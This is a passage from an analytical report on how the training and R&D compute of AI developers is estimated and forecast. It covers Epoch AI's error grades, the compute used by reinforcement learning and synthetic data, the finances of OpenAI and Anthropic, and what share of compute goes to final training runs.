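The training compute field covers both pre-training and fine-tuning. But only 260 models have a separate figure for fine-tuning, so many of the totals probably include little or no fine-tuning compute. A March 2026 copy of the data on DataHub also has a field for post-training compute, which would let forecasters separate it from pre-training compute where developers release enough information.

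All the totals use the same unit, but the operations aren't equally useful. Epoch AI counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although the 32-bit operation is more precise. It also has to convert some published figures, because some developers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others count it as two.

Each entry has a confidence grade, with bounds that Epoch AI intends as 90% confidence intervals. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so each error can be expressed as the time compute takes to grow by the same factor.

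| Grade | 90% bounds | Typical basis | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times higher or lower | Developers reported the figure, or only utilisation is unknown | 9 months |
| Likely | 10 times | An important detail is ambiguous | 19 months |
| Speculative | 31 times | Most of the details are guesses | 29 months |

Published training details can be ambiguous. For example, MedBERT's developers said that they trained the medical language model for a week on one V100 GPU, but not which number format they used or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits for matrix arithmetic. Those choices could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

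Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as Speculative. OpenAI didn't publish the hardware or training time, so Epoch AI estimated both from second-hand reports. The upper bound for a Speculative entry is almost 1,000 times the lower bound, so the GPT-4 entry gives little information about how much compute OpenAI used. Epoch AI marks Speculative entries with a question mark on its graphs.

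Epoch AI's confidence grades are coarse for well-documented models. Llama 2 70B, an earlier Meta model, is graded Confident, which carries error bounds of a factor of 3. Estimating its training compute from chip-hours gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and estimating it from parameters and tokens gives 8.4 × 10²³, only 9% more. The same grade covers models whose utilisation Epoch AI had to guess, so a forecaster who applied the factor of 3 to every Confident entry would overstate the error for the best-documented ones.

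The grade also applies to whichever is least certain of the model's compute, parameter count and amount of training data. That is usually compute, but a model with accurately reported compute could still have a poor grade because the amount of data it trained on is unknown.

### Errors in the growth rate

A forecast depends on how fast compute grew, so an error matters only if it changes the estimated growth rate. Suppose Epoch AI assumed 40% utilisation for every model, and the true figure was always 30%. All estimates from chip-hours would be a third too high, but the growth rate would be correct because the error would be the same every year.

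Assuming constant utilisation would give the wrong growth rate for training compute if utilisation had changed over time. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2) among 22 leading models with utilisation figures. The evidence is weak, but if the trend is real, someone who assumed constant utilisation would measure 4-fold annual growth when compute had grown 4.4-fold.

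Assumptions about number formats could have a similar effect. When Epoch AI doesn't know the format, it assumes the model was trained with 16-bit numbers if the chip was designed to process them quickly. If developers have since switched to 8-bit numbers, estimates for newer models will be too low by up to a factor of two, and growth in training compute will appear slower than it was.

Independent errors in compute estimates can distort a growth rate calculated from only a few models. If two models were released six years apart, each estimate could be off by a factor of 3, and compute really grew 4-fold a year, the estimates could imply annual growth of anywhere from about 2.8-fold to 5.8-fold. With more models, the errors partly cancel. If the estimates for 25 models each have an independent error of up to a factor of 3, their geometric mean will usually be within a factor of about 1.25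 of the true geometric mean.

Adding more models does not reduce an error that all their compute estimates share. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.2-fold annual growth has an 80% interval of 3.7 to 4.6, which it calculated by repeatedly drawing random samples from its 63 leading models. This interval reflects differences between models, so if Epoch AI had made the same mistake about all the recent ones, the growth rate would be wrong but the interval would be just as narrow.

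### Models missing from the data

The growth rate also depends on which models are in the database. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* explains that staff find models through papers, news coverage, benchmarks and developers' announcements. They usually add the most prominent releases within days but can take months to add others. The database covers language and vision models better than audio models, and recent models better than those from before 2010.

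Epoch AI labels a model notable if it meets at least one of several criteria, such as having more than a million monthly users or 5,000 citations. Another is a training cost above $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater, so the threshold rises as companies spend more. When a model family has several sizes, Epoch AI also favors the version that used the most compute. Smaller models are therefore more likely to be missing from its database, and Epoch AI notes that developers are less likely to document them publicly.

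Missing information can distort the compute trend even for forecasters who want only the largest models, though it is less of a problem for them. Epoch AI separated the growth in leading models' training compute into three parts. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and training time 1.53-fold. Multiplied together, these imply that compute grew about 3.6-fold a year. When Epoch AI used only the models for which it knew all three, it got 4.3-fold. It attributes the difference to different models lacking different pieces of information.

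Epoch AI's analysis introduces another bias by keeping only models that ranked in the top ten by estimated compute when they were released. A model whose compute is overestimated is more likely to reach the top ten, so the selected estimates will be too high on average. If estimates have become less accurate as developers disclose less, this bias will have grown and the measured trend will be too steep. Epoch AI found similar growth rates using the top five and the top fifteen, which suggests that the choice of ten matters little, but this doesn't rule out the bias because all three groups depend on the same estimates.

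### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The formula 6 × N × D was designed for pre-training, in which the model learns from every token it processes. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write its attempts, and writing a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2 operations per parameter. The developer may then discard some attempts and train on the others. A simple version of the count is:

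C ≈ 2 × N × (tokens written) + 6 × N × (tokens used for training)

Suppose Larkfield's model, with 250 billion active parameters, generates 7.5 trillion tokens and trains on all of them. Generation and training together take 0.15 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the model trains on only half of the tokens, the total is about 0.09 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Applying the old formula to the number of training tokens would give an estimate 25% too low in the first case and 40% too low in the second. Most outsiders would not know how many tokens the model generated or how many it trained on.

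Chip-hours include the time a model spends generating text during reinforcement learning, but utilisation is harder to guess for this work. The model generates one token at a time, and the chips often spend more time fetching data from memory than calculating. They may also wait while a program runs or another model grades an attempt. The usual utilisation estimate of 30–50% applies to large pre-training runs, so using it for reinforcement learning will tend to make the compute total too high. Counting training tokens makes the total too low because it leaves out the compute used to generate text. A large gap between the two estimates could therefore indicate heavy reinforcement learning.

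Synthetic data creates an even bigger gap because the standard formula includes only the compute used to train on the data, not the compute used to generate it. If a model with a trillion active parameters generates the data, it uses 2 trillion operations per token, and Larkfield's smaller model then uses 1.5 trillion to train on each token. If Larkfield keeps only a tenth of the generated tokens, producing each one it keeps takes over 13 times as much compute as training on it.

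Even detailed model cards rarely have the numbers needed for this calculation. In its card for Llama 3.1, Meta mentions more than 25 million synthetic examples in the fine-tuning data but doesn't say how long they were, how many others it rejected or how much compute it took to generate them.

For older models, these omissions made little difference. Epoch AI allowed for post-training of up to 30% of the underlying model's compute in OpenAI's o-series, and even 30% is small compared with an uncertainty of a factor of 3. But an omission that grows over time affects the estimated trend. If post-training rose from 1% to 30% of pre-training compute over two years and an estimator left it out, the estimated growth would be too low by about 13% a year.

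Post-training can improve a model's capabilities much more than its share of compute suggests. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They still prefer to count pre-training alone, partly because the established relationships between compute and performance are based on pre-training. That is practical for a regulator who wants a simple threshold, but a forecaster who left out post-training compute would credit better algorithms for gains that compute helped produce.

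### What developers disclose

In 2022, outsiders could find the figures needed to estimate training compute for many of the largest language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* has a table of parameters, training tokens and FLOP for GPT-3, LaMDA, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's PaLM. PaLM used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times as much as GPT-3. In 2023, Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports for GPT-4.

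The best data now come from developers that release their models for download. Meta reported the parameters, tokens, chip-hours and utilisation for Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek published a breakdown of its chip-hours for V3. This skews the evidence towards open models. If companies that keep their models closed have increased their training compute faster, a trend based on well-documented models will underestimate growth.

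The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission when a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times that amount. Heim and Koessler list other duties for such models, including testing them, reducing their risks, protecting them from theft and reporting serious incidents, but none requires the company to publish how much compute it used. Even if the Commission named every model above the threshold, forecasters would learn only that each had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

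Published totals can also be hard to compare. In 2024, Heim and Koessler found that there was no standard method for measuring training compute. They argued that the details mattered little because compute was growing about fourfold a year, so a 50% disagreement equaled less than four months of growth. That holds only if developers keep using the same method. Larkfield's training compute figure doubled when the rule for synthetic data changed.

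If the developer of a closed frontier model released in 2026 publishes neither the model's size nor its hardware, outsiders have to rely on press reports and benchmark scores, and their compute estimates are likely to be Speculative. Epoch AI also estimates compute for whole companies. Its AI Chip Users explorer, launched in September 2026, covers five of the leading developers and divides their compute among research, training and inference.

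## How is a company's total R&D compute estimated?

Outsiders can estimate a company's total R&D compute from what it spent on computing or from the chips it had. They can take the computing costs from financial records, subtract the cost of serving customers and convert the remaining dollars into FLOP. Alternatively, they can start with the number of chips, or the power supply of the data centres that hold them, and work out how much of that capacity went to R&D.

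### From dollars to FLOP

The best-known example of the accounting route is OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference that year, plus $1 billion on research compute amortised over "multiple years". Amortising spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so a company that buys $2 billion of research compute and amortises it over two years records $1 billion in each.

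OpenAI's schedule isn't public. Epoch AI guessed two years, so it treated the $1 billion as half of a $2 billion bill for research compute in 2024. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion of R&D compute. On a four-year schedule, the $1 billion would be a quarter of a $4 billion bill, and the total would be $7 billion.

This calculation assumes that the whole charge came from compute that OpenAI bought in 2024. If OpenAI had also amortised research compute in earlier years, part of the charge came from that earlier spending, and OpenAI spent less in 2024 than the calculation implies. Suppose its research spending tripled every year. On a two-year schedule, spending $0.5 billion in 2023 and $1.5 billion in 2024 would produce a $1 billion charge in 2024. On a four-year schedule, the same charge would imply spending of $2.7 billion in 2024.

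| Amortisation schedule | R&D total if the charge is all from 2024 | R&D total if research spending tripled yearly |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Two years | $5.0 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Four years | $7.0 billion | $5.7 billion |

The reported figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the final quarter. Epoch AI checked them against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. Spending $1.8 billion to serve customers would leave a margin of about 50%, which is plausible, but somewhat different figures would be too.

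The conversion to FLOP uses the chip-hour formula, with chip-hours inferred from spending:

R&D compute ≈ (R&D spending ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

At $2 per H100-hour, $5 billion buys 2.5 billion chip-hours. At 40% utilisation of the H100's peak 16-bit speed, that comes to 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 94 times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. But Epoch AI considered prices from $1.50 to $3 possible for OpenAI's H100s. Combining that range with utilisation of 30–50% gives 1.8 to 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The lower half of this range is more likely, since chips spend more time idle during experiments than during large training runs.

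When a company's inference costs are unknown, they can be estimated from its gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI used press reports of $4.5 billion in revenue and a 40% gross margin, which imply that serving customers cost $2.7 billion. The same reports gave $4.1 billion for training, which Epoch AI took to be all of Anthropic's R&D compute. Direct costs can also include customer support and other expenses, so this method may overstate inference costs.

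### OpenAI from 2018 to 2025

Whitfill and colleagues took the early years of their OpenAI series from Form 990s, the public tax returns that US non-profits must file, and the later years from Epoch AI's company data, which rely heavily on press reports. They converted dollars into FLOP by reversing a published method for estimating the dollar cost of a training run. The resulting series is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

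Epoch AI's data already separated R&D from inference, but for 2018 and 2022 Whitfill and colleagues assumed that OpenAI spent nothing on inference. That assumption is safe for 2018, when OpenAI had no commercial product, but less safe for 2022, when it sold access to its models and, in November, launched ChatGPT. If a fifth of OpenAI's compute in 2022 served customers, the R&D figure for that year is 25% too high.

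An error in the 2022 figure has little effect on the trend, because 2022 is near the middle of the series, where raising a point barely changes the slope. Errors at either end affect it more, and the 2025 figure can't have been final, because the paper came out in November of that year. If growth were calculated from the first and last years alone, a 2025 figure double the true value would make true growth of 4-fold a year look like 4.4-fold. Over a single year, the same error would make 4-fold growth look like 8-fold, so a longer series makes the growth estimate less sensitive to such errors.

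### Counting chips

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had a power capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into numbers of chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. It then divides the added power by the power each type of chip needs, including its share of the power for the server and other equipment.

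Epoch AI then expresses the total in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, so a GB200, a newer Nvidia chip, counts as 2.53 H100s. One megawatt can run about 690 H100s or 480 GB200s, but the 480 GB200s provide as much computing power as 1,210 H100s. As OpenAI moved to newer chips, its computing power therefore grew faster than its electricity use.

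Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) at the end of 2025. The total excludes chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, but those chips aren't used for R&D.

Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only computing equipment, not cooling and other overheads. If they do include overheads, the equipment's power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7, but growth hardly changes as long as OpenAI used the same definition every year. Rounding barely affects the 1.9-gigawatt figure, but it makes growth more uncertain. The 0.2-gigawatt figure could stand for anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so average growth in power could be anywhere from 2.8-fold to 3.6-fold a year, instead of 3.1-fold.

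To check the method, Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's chip count from its cloud bills, which were $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. In this check, the power-based figure for 2024 was 384,000, slightly different from the published figure.

| Method | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 4.5-fold |
| Spending | 506,000 | 1.64 million | 3.2-fold |

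The 2025 figures are only 6% apart, which supports both methods as estimates of how much compute OpenAI had. But a forecaster needs the growth rate, and the two methods give different growth rates. Epoch AI prefers the power-based estimate because comparing annual bills with a count of chips requires first converting the bills into a rate of spending on one date.

The amortisation guess may be part of the problem. The $6.8 billion for 2024 equals the $5 billion of R&D compute plus $1.8 billion of inference, so it appears to reflect the assumed two-year amortisation schedule. If the 2025 bill needs no such adjustment, OpenAI's compute spending grew 2.4-fold from 2024 to 2025 with the 2024 figure on a two-year schedule, 2.8-fold with no amortisation and 1.9-fold on a four-year schedule.

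Compute is harder to estimate for an AI laboratory that is part of a larger company. Google doesn't publish how many of its chips are used by Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from Google's total of about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, including some that runs DeepMind's models for customers. The rest is split between DeepMind and other uses, such as recommender systems. The later estimate for DeepMind has a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, much wider than the interval for OpenAI.

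### From a year-end count to a year's compute

The number of chips on 31 December is a stock, but R&D compute in a given year depends on how many chips the company had throughout that year. If the stock grew at a steady percentage rate, the average is:

average stock = (end − start) ÷ ln(end ÷ start)

For OpenAI in 2025, that gives an average of about 900,000 H100-equivalents, just over half the year-end figure. Assuming that OpenAI had its year-end chips all year would therefore overstate its 2025 compute almost twofold. Growth estimates are less affected. The average rose 4.2-fold from about 214,000 in 2024, while the year-end stock rose 4.5-fold.

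The next step is to subtract inference compute. R&D's share was 74% in 2024, based on spending figures ($5 billion out of $6.8 billion), and about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI. R&D therefore used an average of about 158,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 450,000 in 2025, a 2.9-fold increase.

The accounting method gives a lower figure for the same year. Half of the 2025 cloud bill is about $8.2 billion, 1.6 times the $5 billion for 2024. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If OpenAI's rental costs followed that trend, its R&D compute grew only 2.1-fold.

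Comparing the two routes also gives some evidence about amortisation. If OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on an average of 214,000 H100-equivalents in 2024, it paid about $3.60 per H100-equivalent hour. That is already high, since Epoch AI says the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental fell from around $3 in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. The simple four-year reading implies a $4 billion research bill, which would raise the price OpenAI paid to about $4.70. That reading therefore looks unlikely, although OpenAI may have obtained its chips earlier in the year than steady growth suggests, or its bill may have covered more than chips.

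### Anthropic's S-1

Companies file an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before they first sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed its public version on 26 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, published detailed accounts when they listed in January, but Anthropic is far larger.

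Anthropic reported compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. This total covers everything from training to serving customers. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost among them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

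Tom's Hardware made its own estimate of the part that didn't serve customers:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

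The last row is the first row minus the second and third, apart from rounding. It is a minimum because the cost of free access is a maximum and cost of revenue may include expenses other than compute. On these estimates, Anthropic's non-customer compute spending grew about 5-fold while its total grew 3.8-fold. OpenAI's R&D compute grew more slowly than its total in 2025, so using total compute as a stand-in can overstate or understate growth in R&D compute.

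The estimate still depends on the undisclosed rule that Anthropic must have used to calculate its cost of revenue. The choice of rule is partly arbitrary because the same chips can be used for both training and serving customers. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic uses some of its Amazon chips for training in the evening and pauses those runs during the day, when customers need the chips.

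Suppose Larkfield pays $300 million a month for chips that serve customers for 16 hours a day and train models for the other 8. If it divides the bill by hours, training costs $100 million. But Larkfield might argue that it would have to rent the chips for its customers anyway, and charge almost nothing to training. Either rule is defensible, and switching between them would look like a large change in R&D spending. Counting FLOP avoids having to divide the bill, but requires a record of what the chips were doing.

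The filings also let us check earlier leaks. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, based on a draft prospectus, puts the company's 2025 spending on compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion. The press had reported a leaked figure of $6.8 billion for cloud compute, about 7% less, though the two categories may not match exactly. Epoch AI had allowed for an error of about 20% in either direction.

Annual compute totals go out of date quickly. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, and nearly $10 billion in the third, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The third quarter alone cost more than the whole first half. In its November 2026 comparison, Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. These rates measure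 dollars spent on all compute, so neither can be used directly as the growth rate of R&D compute.

### Models as research assistants

Companies use a growing amount of compute to run AI models that help their own staff. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, the median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of inference a day, valued at the prices customers pay. Across its research organisation, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of effort for every human workday. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the humans worked.

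The dollar figures overstate the cost of this compute because customer prices include a profit margin. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs. If OpenAI's margin were similar, inference priced at $600 would cost it about $90. But according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, coding-agent spending by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month.

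Experimental compute includes, by default, the compute used to run agents that write code or read through results, although this work is neither a training run nor an experiment. In the equation for algorithmic progress, such an agent is closer to research labour, L. A single task can involve both research labour and an experiment, if an agent runs on one group of chips while the experiment it started runs on another.

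Some internal use of compute isn't R&D. The Next Web reports that nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees use Codex, its coding agent, and that the legal team's use has grown rapidly. That use doesn't serve customers, so subtracting customer inference from total compute counts it as R&D. The estimate for Anthropic has the same problem because it combines training and research with internal use.

Suppose Larkfield triples its training and experimental compute in a year, from 6.0 × 10²⁶ to 18.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and starts using another 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP to run research agents. Its total R&D compute then grows 3.5-fold. Both growth rates are correct, but a forecaster who uses the larger one assumes that agents contribute to progress in the same way as training and experiments. OpenAI's record before 2026 contains too little agent use to test that assumption.

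### Errors in levels and in growth

As with training compute, errors distort the estimated growth rate only if they change over time, and many of the errors in R&D compute estimates can change.

| Source of error | Effect on the level | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Amortisation | OpenAI's 2024 R&D spending could be $4–7 billion | Large if the adjustment is wrong in only some years |
| Chip prices | Factor of 2 between $1.50 and $3 an hour | Only if prices depart from the assumed trend |
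| Utilisation | Factor of 1.7 between 30% and 50% | Only if utilisation changes |
| Definition of power capacity | Factor of 1.1–1.7 | Very small if the definition stays the same |
| Rounded power figures | Up to 25% at 0.2 gigawatts | Large for short series that start small |
| Year-end stock used as a yearly average | Almost a factor of 2 for OpenAI in 2025 | Small if growth is steady |
| Division between customers and R&D | Depends on the company's rule | Large if the rule or the true share changes |
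| Internal use of models | Uncertain | Growing, because use is rising quickly |

Chip prices have recently become a more serious problem for growth estimates. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% in 2026 by May, instead of falling as chips became more cost-effective. A forecaster who assumed the usual 30% annual improvement would overestimate the compute of a company paying the new market price by about 70%. Long contracts protect companies from some of this increase, but Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic buys short-term compute, usually at a higher price, when demand exceeds its capacity.

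Cash payments can also mislead about when compute was used. *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, from Where's Your Ed At, quotes a report that Anthropic burned $5.6 billion of cash in 2024, more than half of it on a one-off payment for access to data centres. That payment alone exceeded the roughly $2.5 billion that the press reported for Anthropic's cloud compute that year. Counting it as compute used in 2024 would overstate that year's compute and understate growth in 2025. The expenses in the S-1 are safer to use because Anthropic records them as compute becomes available.

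Changing methods partway through a series also distorts estimated growth. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, based on spending, and about 1.19 million at the end of 2025, based mainly on power, which implies 5.7-fold growth. But the power figure comes from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of its own. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, or 45% using the $7.33 billion from the draft prospectus. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them, but some of the 5.7-fold growth could come from the change of method.

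Even an accurate count of H100-equivalents measures only peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI found that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on how fast chips move data. As more R&D consists of models generating text, H100-equivalents will therefore understate growth in the amount of that work a company can do.

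## What share of R&D compute goes to final training runs, and is it stable?

Final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, spent a larger share, but less than a quarter. Figures from some developers of open models imply a third to two-thirds, though these developers counted only the experiments behind particular models. There is much less evidence about how the share changes over time. OpenAI's share probably fell in 2025, because its R&D spending rose while its new flagship model, GPT-5, used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

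### OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax

Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate how much compute went into the final training runs. Denain and Wu combined the two kinds of data and compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Spending period | Release dates of the models counted | Training share |
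|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 2025 | 22.6% |

The release dates run one quarter behind the spending because companies pay for a model's compute months before they release it. This lag matters a lot for OpenAI. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it between about May and September 2024. Epoch AI estimated its cost from 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, or four-fifths of OpenAI's spending on final runs in the table. Without the lag, GPT-4.5 would count toward 2025, and final runs' share for 2024 would be only about 2%.

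OpenAI's 9.6% therefore depends mostly on the cost of one model, GPT-4.5. If every input were at the top of its range, the model would have cost $1.2 billion and the share would be about 26%. If every input were at the bottom, it would have cost $130 million and the share would be about 4%. The R&D total is also uncertain because it depends on a guess about amortisation. The share would be 12% with a total of $4 billion and 7% with a total of $7 billion.

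Treating all "training" spending in company accounts as spending on final runs can cause a much larger error. Documents OpenAI showed investors listed $3 billion for training, or 60% of the R&D total. Epoch AI could trace only about $0.5 billion to the final runs of released models. Most of the other $2.5 billion presumably went to trial runs and to models that OpenAI never released, which count as experimental compute here. A forecaster who used the $3 billion as C would overstate C about sixfold.

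For Z.ai and MiniMax, Denain and Wu converted each model's training compute into chip-hours and then into dollars. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and pre-training utilisation of 15–35%, which is lower than Epoch AI's usual range because the H800 chips sold in China have slower memory and connections than H100s. Under these assumptions, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP could cost $12 million to $56 million, or 6% to 26% of Z.ai's R&D compute spending.

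To find out how such uncertainties combine, they ran a simulation with 50,000 random draws. Each draw applied one utilisation and one price to every model, since they reasoned that both depend mainly on the market and the period. This widens the intervals. If each model had its own price, high and low prices would partly cancel, and the total would look more certain than it is.

The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. Denain and Wu put its utilisation at 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. The middle of the lower range is about a third of the middle of the higher one, so using the lower range would make the same amount of reinforcement learning cost about three times as much. This makes little difference for models with little post-training, but it could noticeably raise the estimated share for reasoning models.

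### One video model

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generation model. MiniMax didn't publish enough about it for a precise estimate, so Denain and Wu gave its training cost a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They put the median at about 40% of MiniMax's training total. They consider this share reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that earn more.

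When they left out the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share fell to 12.2% (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%), almost the same as Z.ai's. But as they point out, 12.2% is too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs from the training total but leaves its experiments in the R&D total. If Hailuo's share of R&D compute matched its share of revenue, the figure for MiniMax's other models would be about 18%.

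Z.ai's share may be too high for a different reason. Its disclosed figure covers fees to outside computing providers for R&D, but not the hardware it owns. Denain and Wu infer from its public disclosures that it relied mainly on outside providers. If its own hardware added a fifth to its R&D compute, the share would fall from 12.3% to about 10%.

These problems could change the order of the three companies, but they are unlikely to change the main finding that most of the money went to something other than final runs. Even in the extreme case for OpenAI, final runs' share is about a quarter.

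### Why the share of FLOP is probably higher

All three figures are shares of spending, but the forecasting model uses FLOP, and a dollar buys fewer FLOP when chips sit idle. Suppose Larkfield spends $10 million on final runs at 30% utilisation and $90 million on experiments at 15%. Each dollar spent on final runs then produces twice as many operations as a dollar spent on experiments, so final runs account for 10% of the spending but 18% of the FLOP.

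If s is the training share of spending, u_C the utilisation of final runs and u_E the utilisation of experiments, and all chips cost the same, then:

training share of FLOP = s·u_C ÷ [s·u_C + (1 − s)·u_E]

If final training runs had the same twofold advantage in utilisation, OpenAI's share would rise from 9.6% to 17.5%, Z.ai's from 12.3% to 22% and MiniMax's from 22.6% to 37%. Denain and Wu expect experiments to have lower utilisation, but nobody has published the actual gap for these companies.

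Reinforcement learning complicates this because it lowers utilisation within the final run. Suppose Larkfield moves half of its training budget from pre-training at 30% utilisation to reinforcement learning at 10%. Training's share of spending stays the same, but training compute in FLOP falls by a third. Training's share of FLOP can therefore change even when its share of spending is stable. Many developers have made roughly this kind of move since 2024.

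### Developers that counted their own experiments

A few developers have published what they used for experiments as well as for final runs. The most detailed account comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that builds the OLMo open models. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports the electricity that the institute's chips used. Before the final runs, the institute carried out 813 development runs to choose settings, data mixtures and training recipes. These took 680,000 GPU-hours and 459 megawatt-hours (MWh). The final runs took 913 MWh, or 67% of the combined energy.

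That 67% includes six models that the institute built for internal experiments and never released. Together they used about 84 MWh, and moving them to experimental compute lowers the training share to 60%.

The OLMo data also suggest that chip utilisation may have been lower during experiments. Development took 41% of the project's 1.65 million GPU-hours but only 33% of its energy. The comparison is rough, however, because the institute trained one of the models on a different supercomputer, and the GPU-hour count may not include that model.

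BLOOM, an open model from 2022, had a much lower share. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) reports that the final run took 1.08 million GPU-hours over 118 days. According to the model's technical paper, *BLOOM* (2022), that run produced about 37% of the project's carbon emissions from computing, and smaller training runs, evaluation and other work produced the rest. If emissions were proportional to chip time, the other work took about 1.8 million GPU-hours.

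Failed runs can be a substantial part of experimental compute, even for a small model. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. The team restarted a training run after a trillion tokens, and the final model trained on 11 trillion. If the failed attempt used a model of the same size, it alone took about 9% as much compute as the final run. DeepSeek's count of GPU-hours for V3 can't be used to calculate the share of compute that went to training, because it leaves out experiments.

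Epoch AI's researchers relied on cases like these before they had data on OpenAI's total R&D compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the full development cost of four large models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, by assuming that total development compute was 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2. This assumption implies that the final run's share was 25% to 83%, with a median of 45%.

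They based the range on four pieces of evidence, and each one counts something different:

- For GPT-3, they counted only the smaller versions that OpenAI trained alongside the main model. These added 14% to the main run's compute. The true amount of experimental compute was almost certainly higher.
- For BLOOM, they used a figure of 63% outside the main run.
- The developers of OPT-175B, a Meta model, put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
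- An estimate for all of Meta's AI infrastructure gave one unit of experimentation for every two of training. It counted some tuning and retraining as training, so the share for final runs alone would be below two-thirds.

Cottier and colleagues gave the GPT-3 figure less weight because it leaves out failed runs and other experiments. They set the upper limit at 4 because they judged that a developer could plausibly need several large experiments before the final run.

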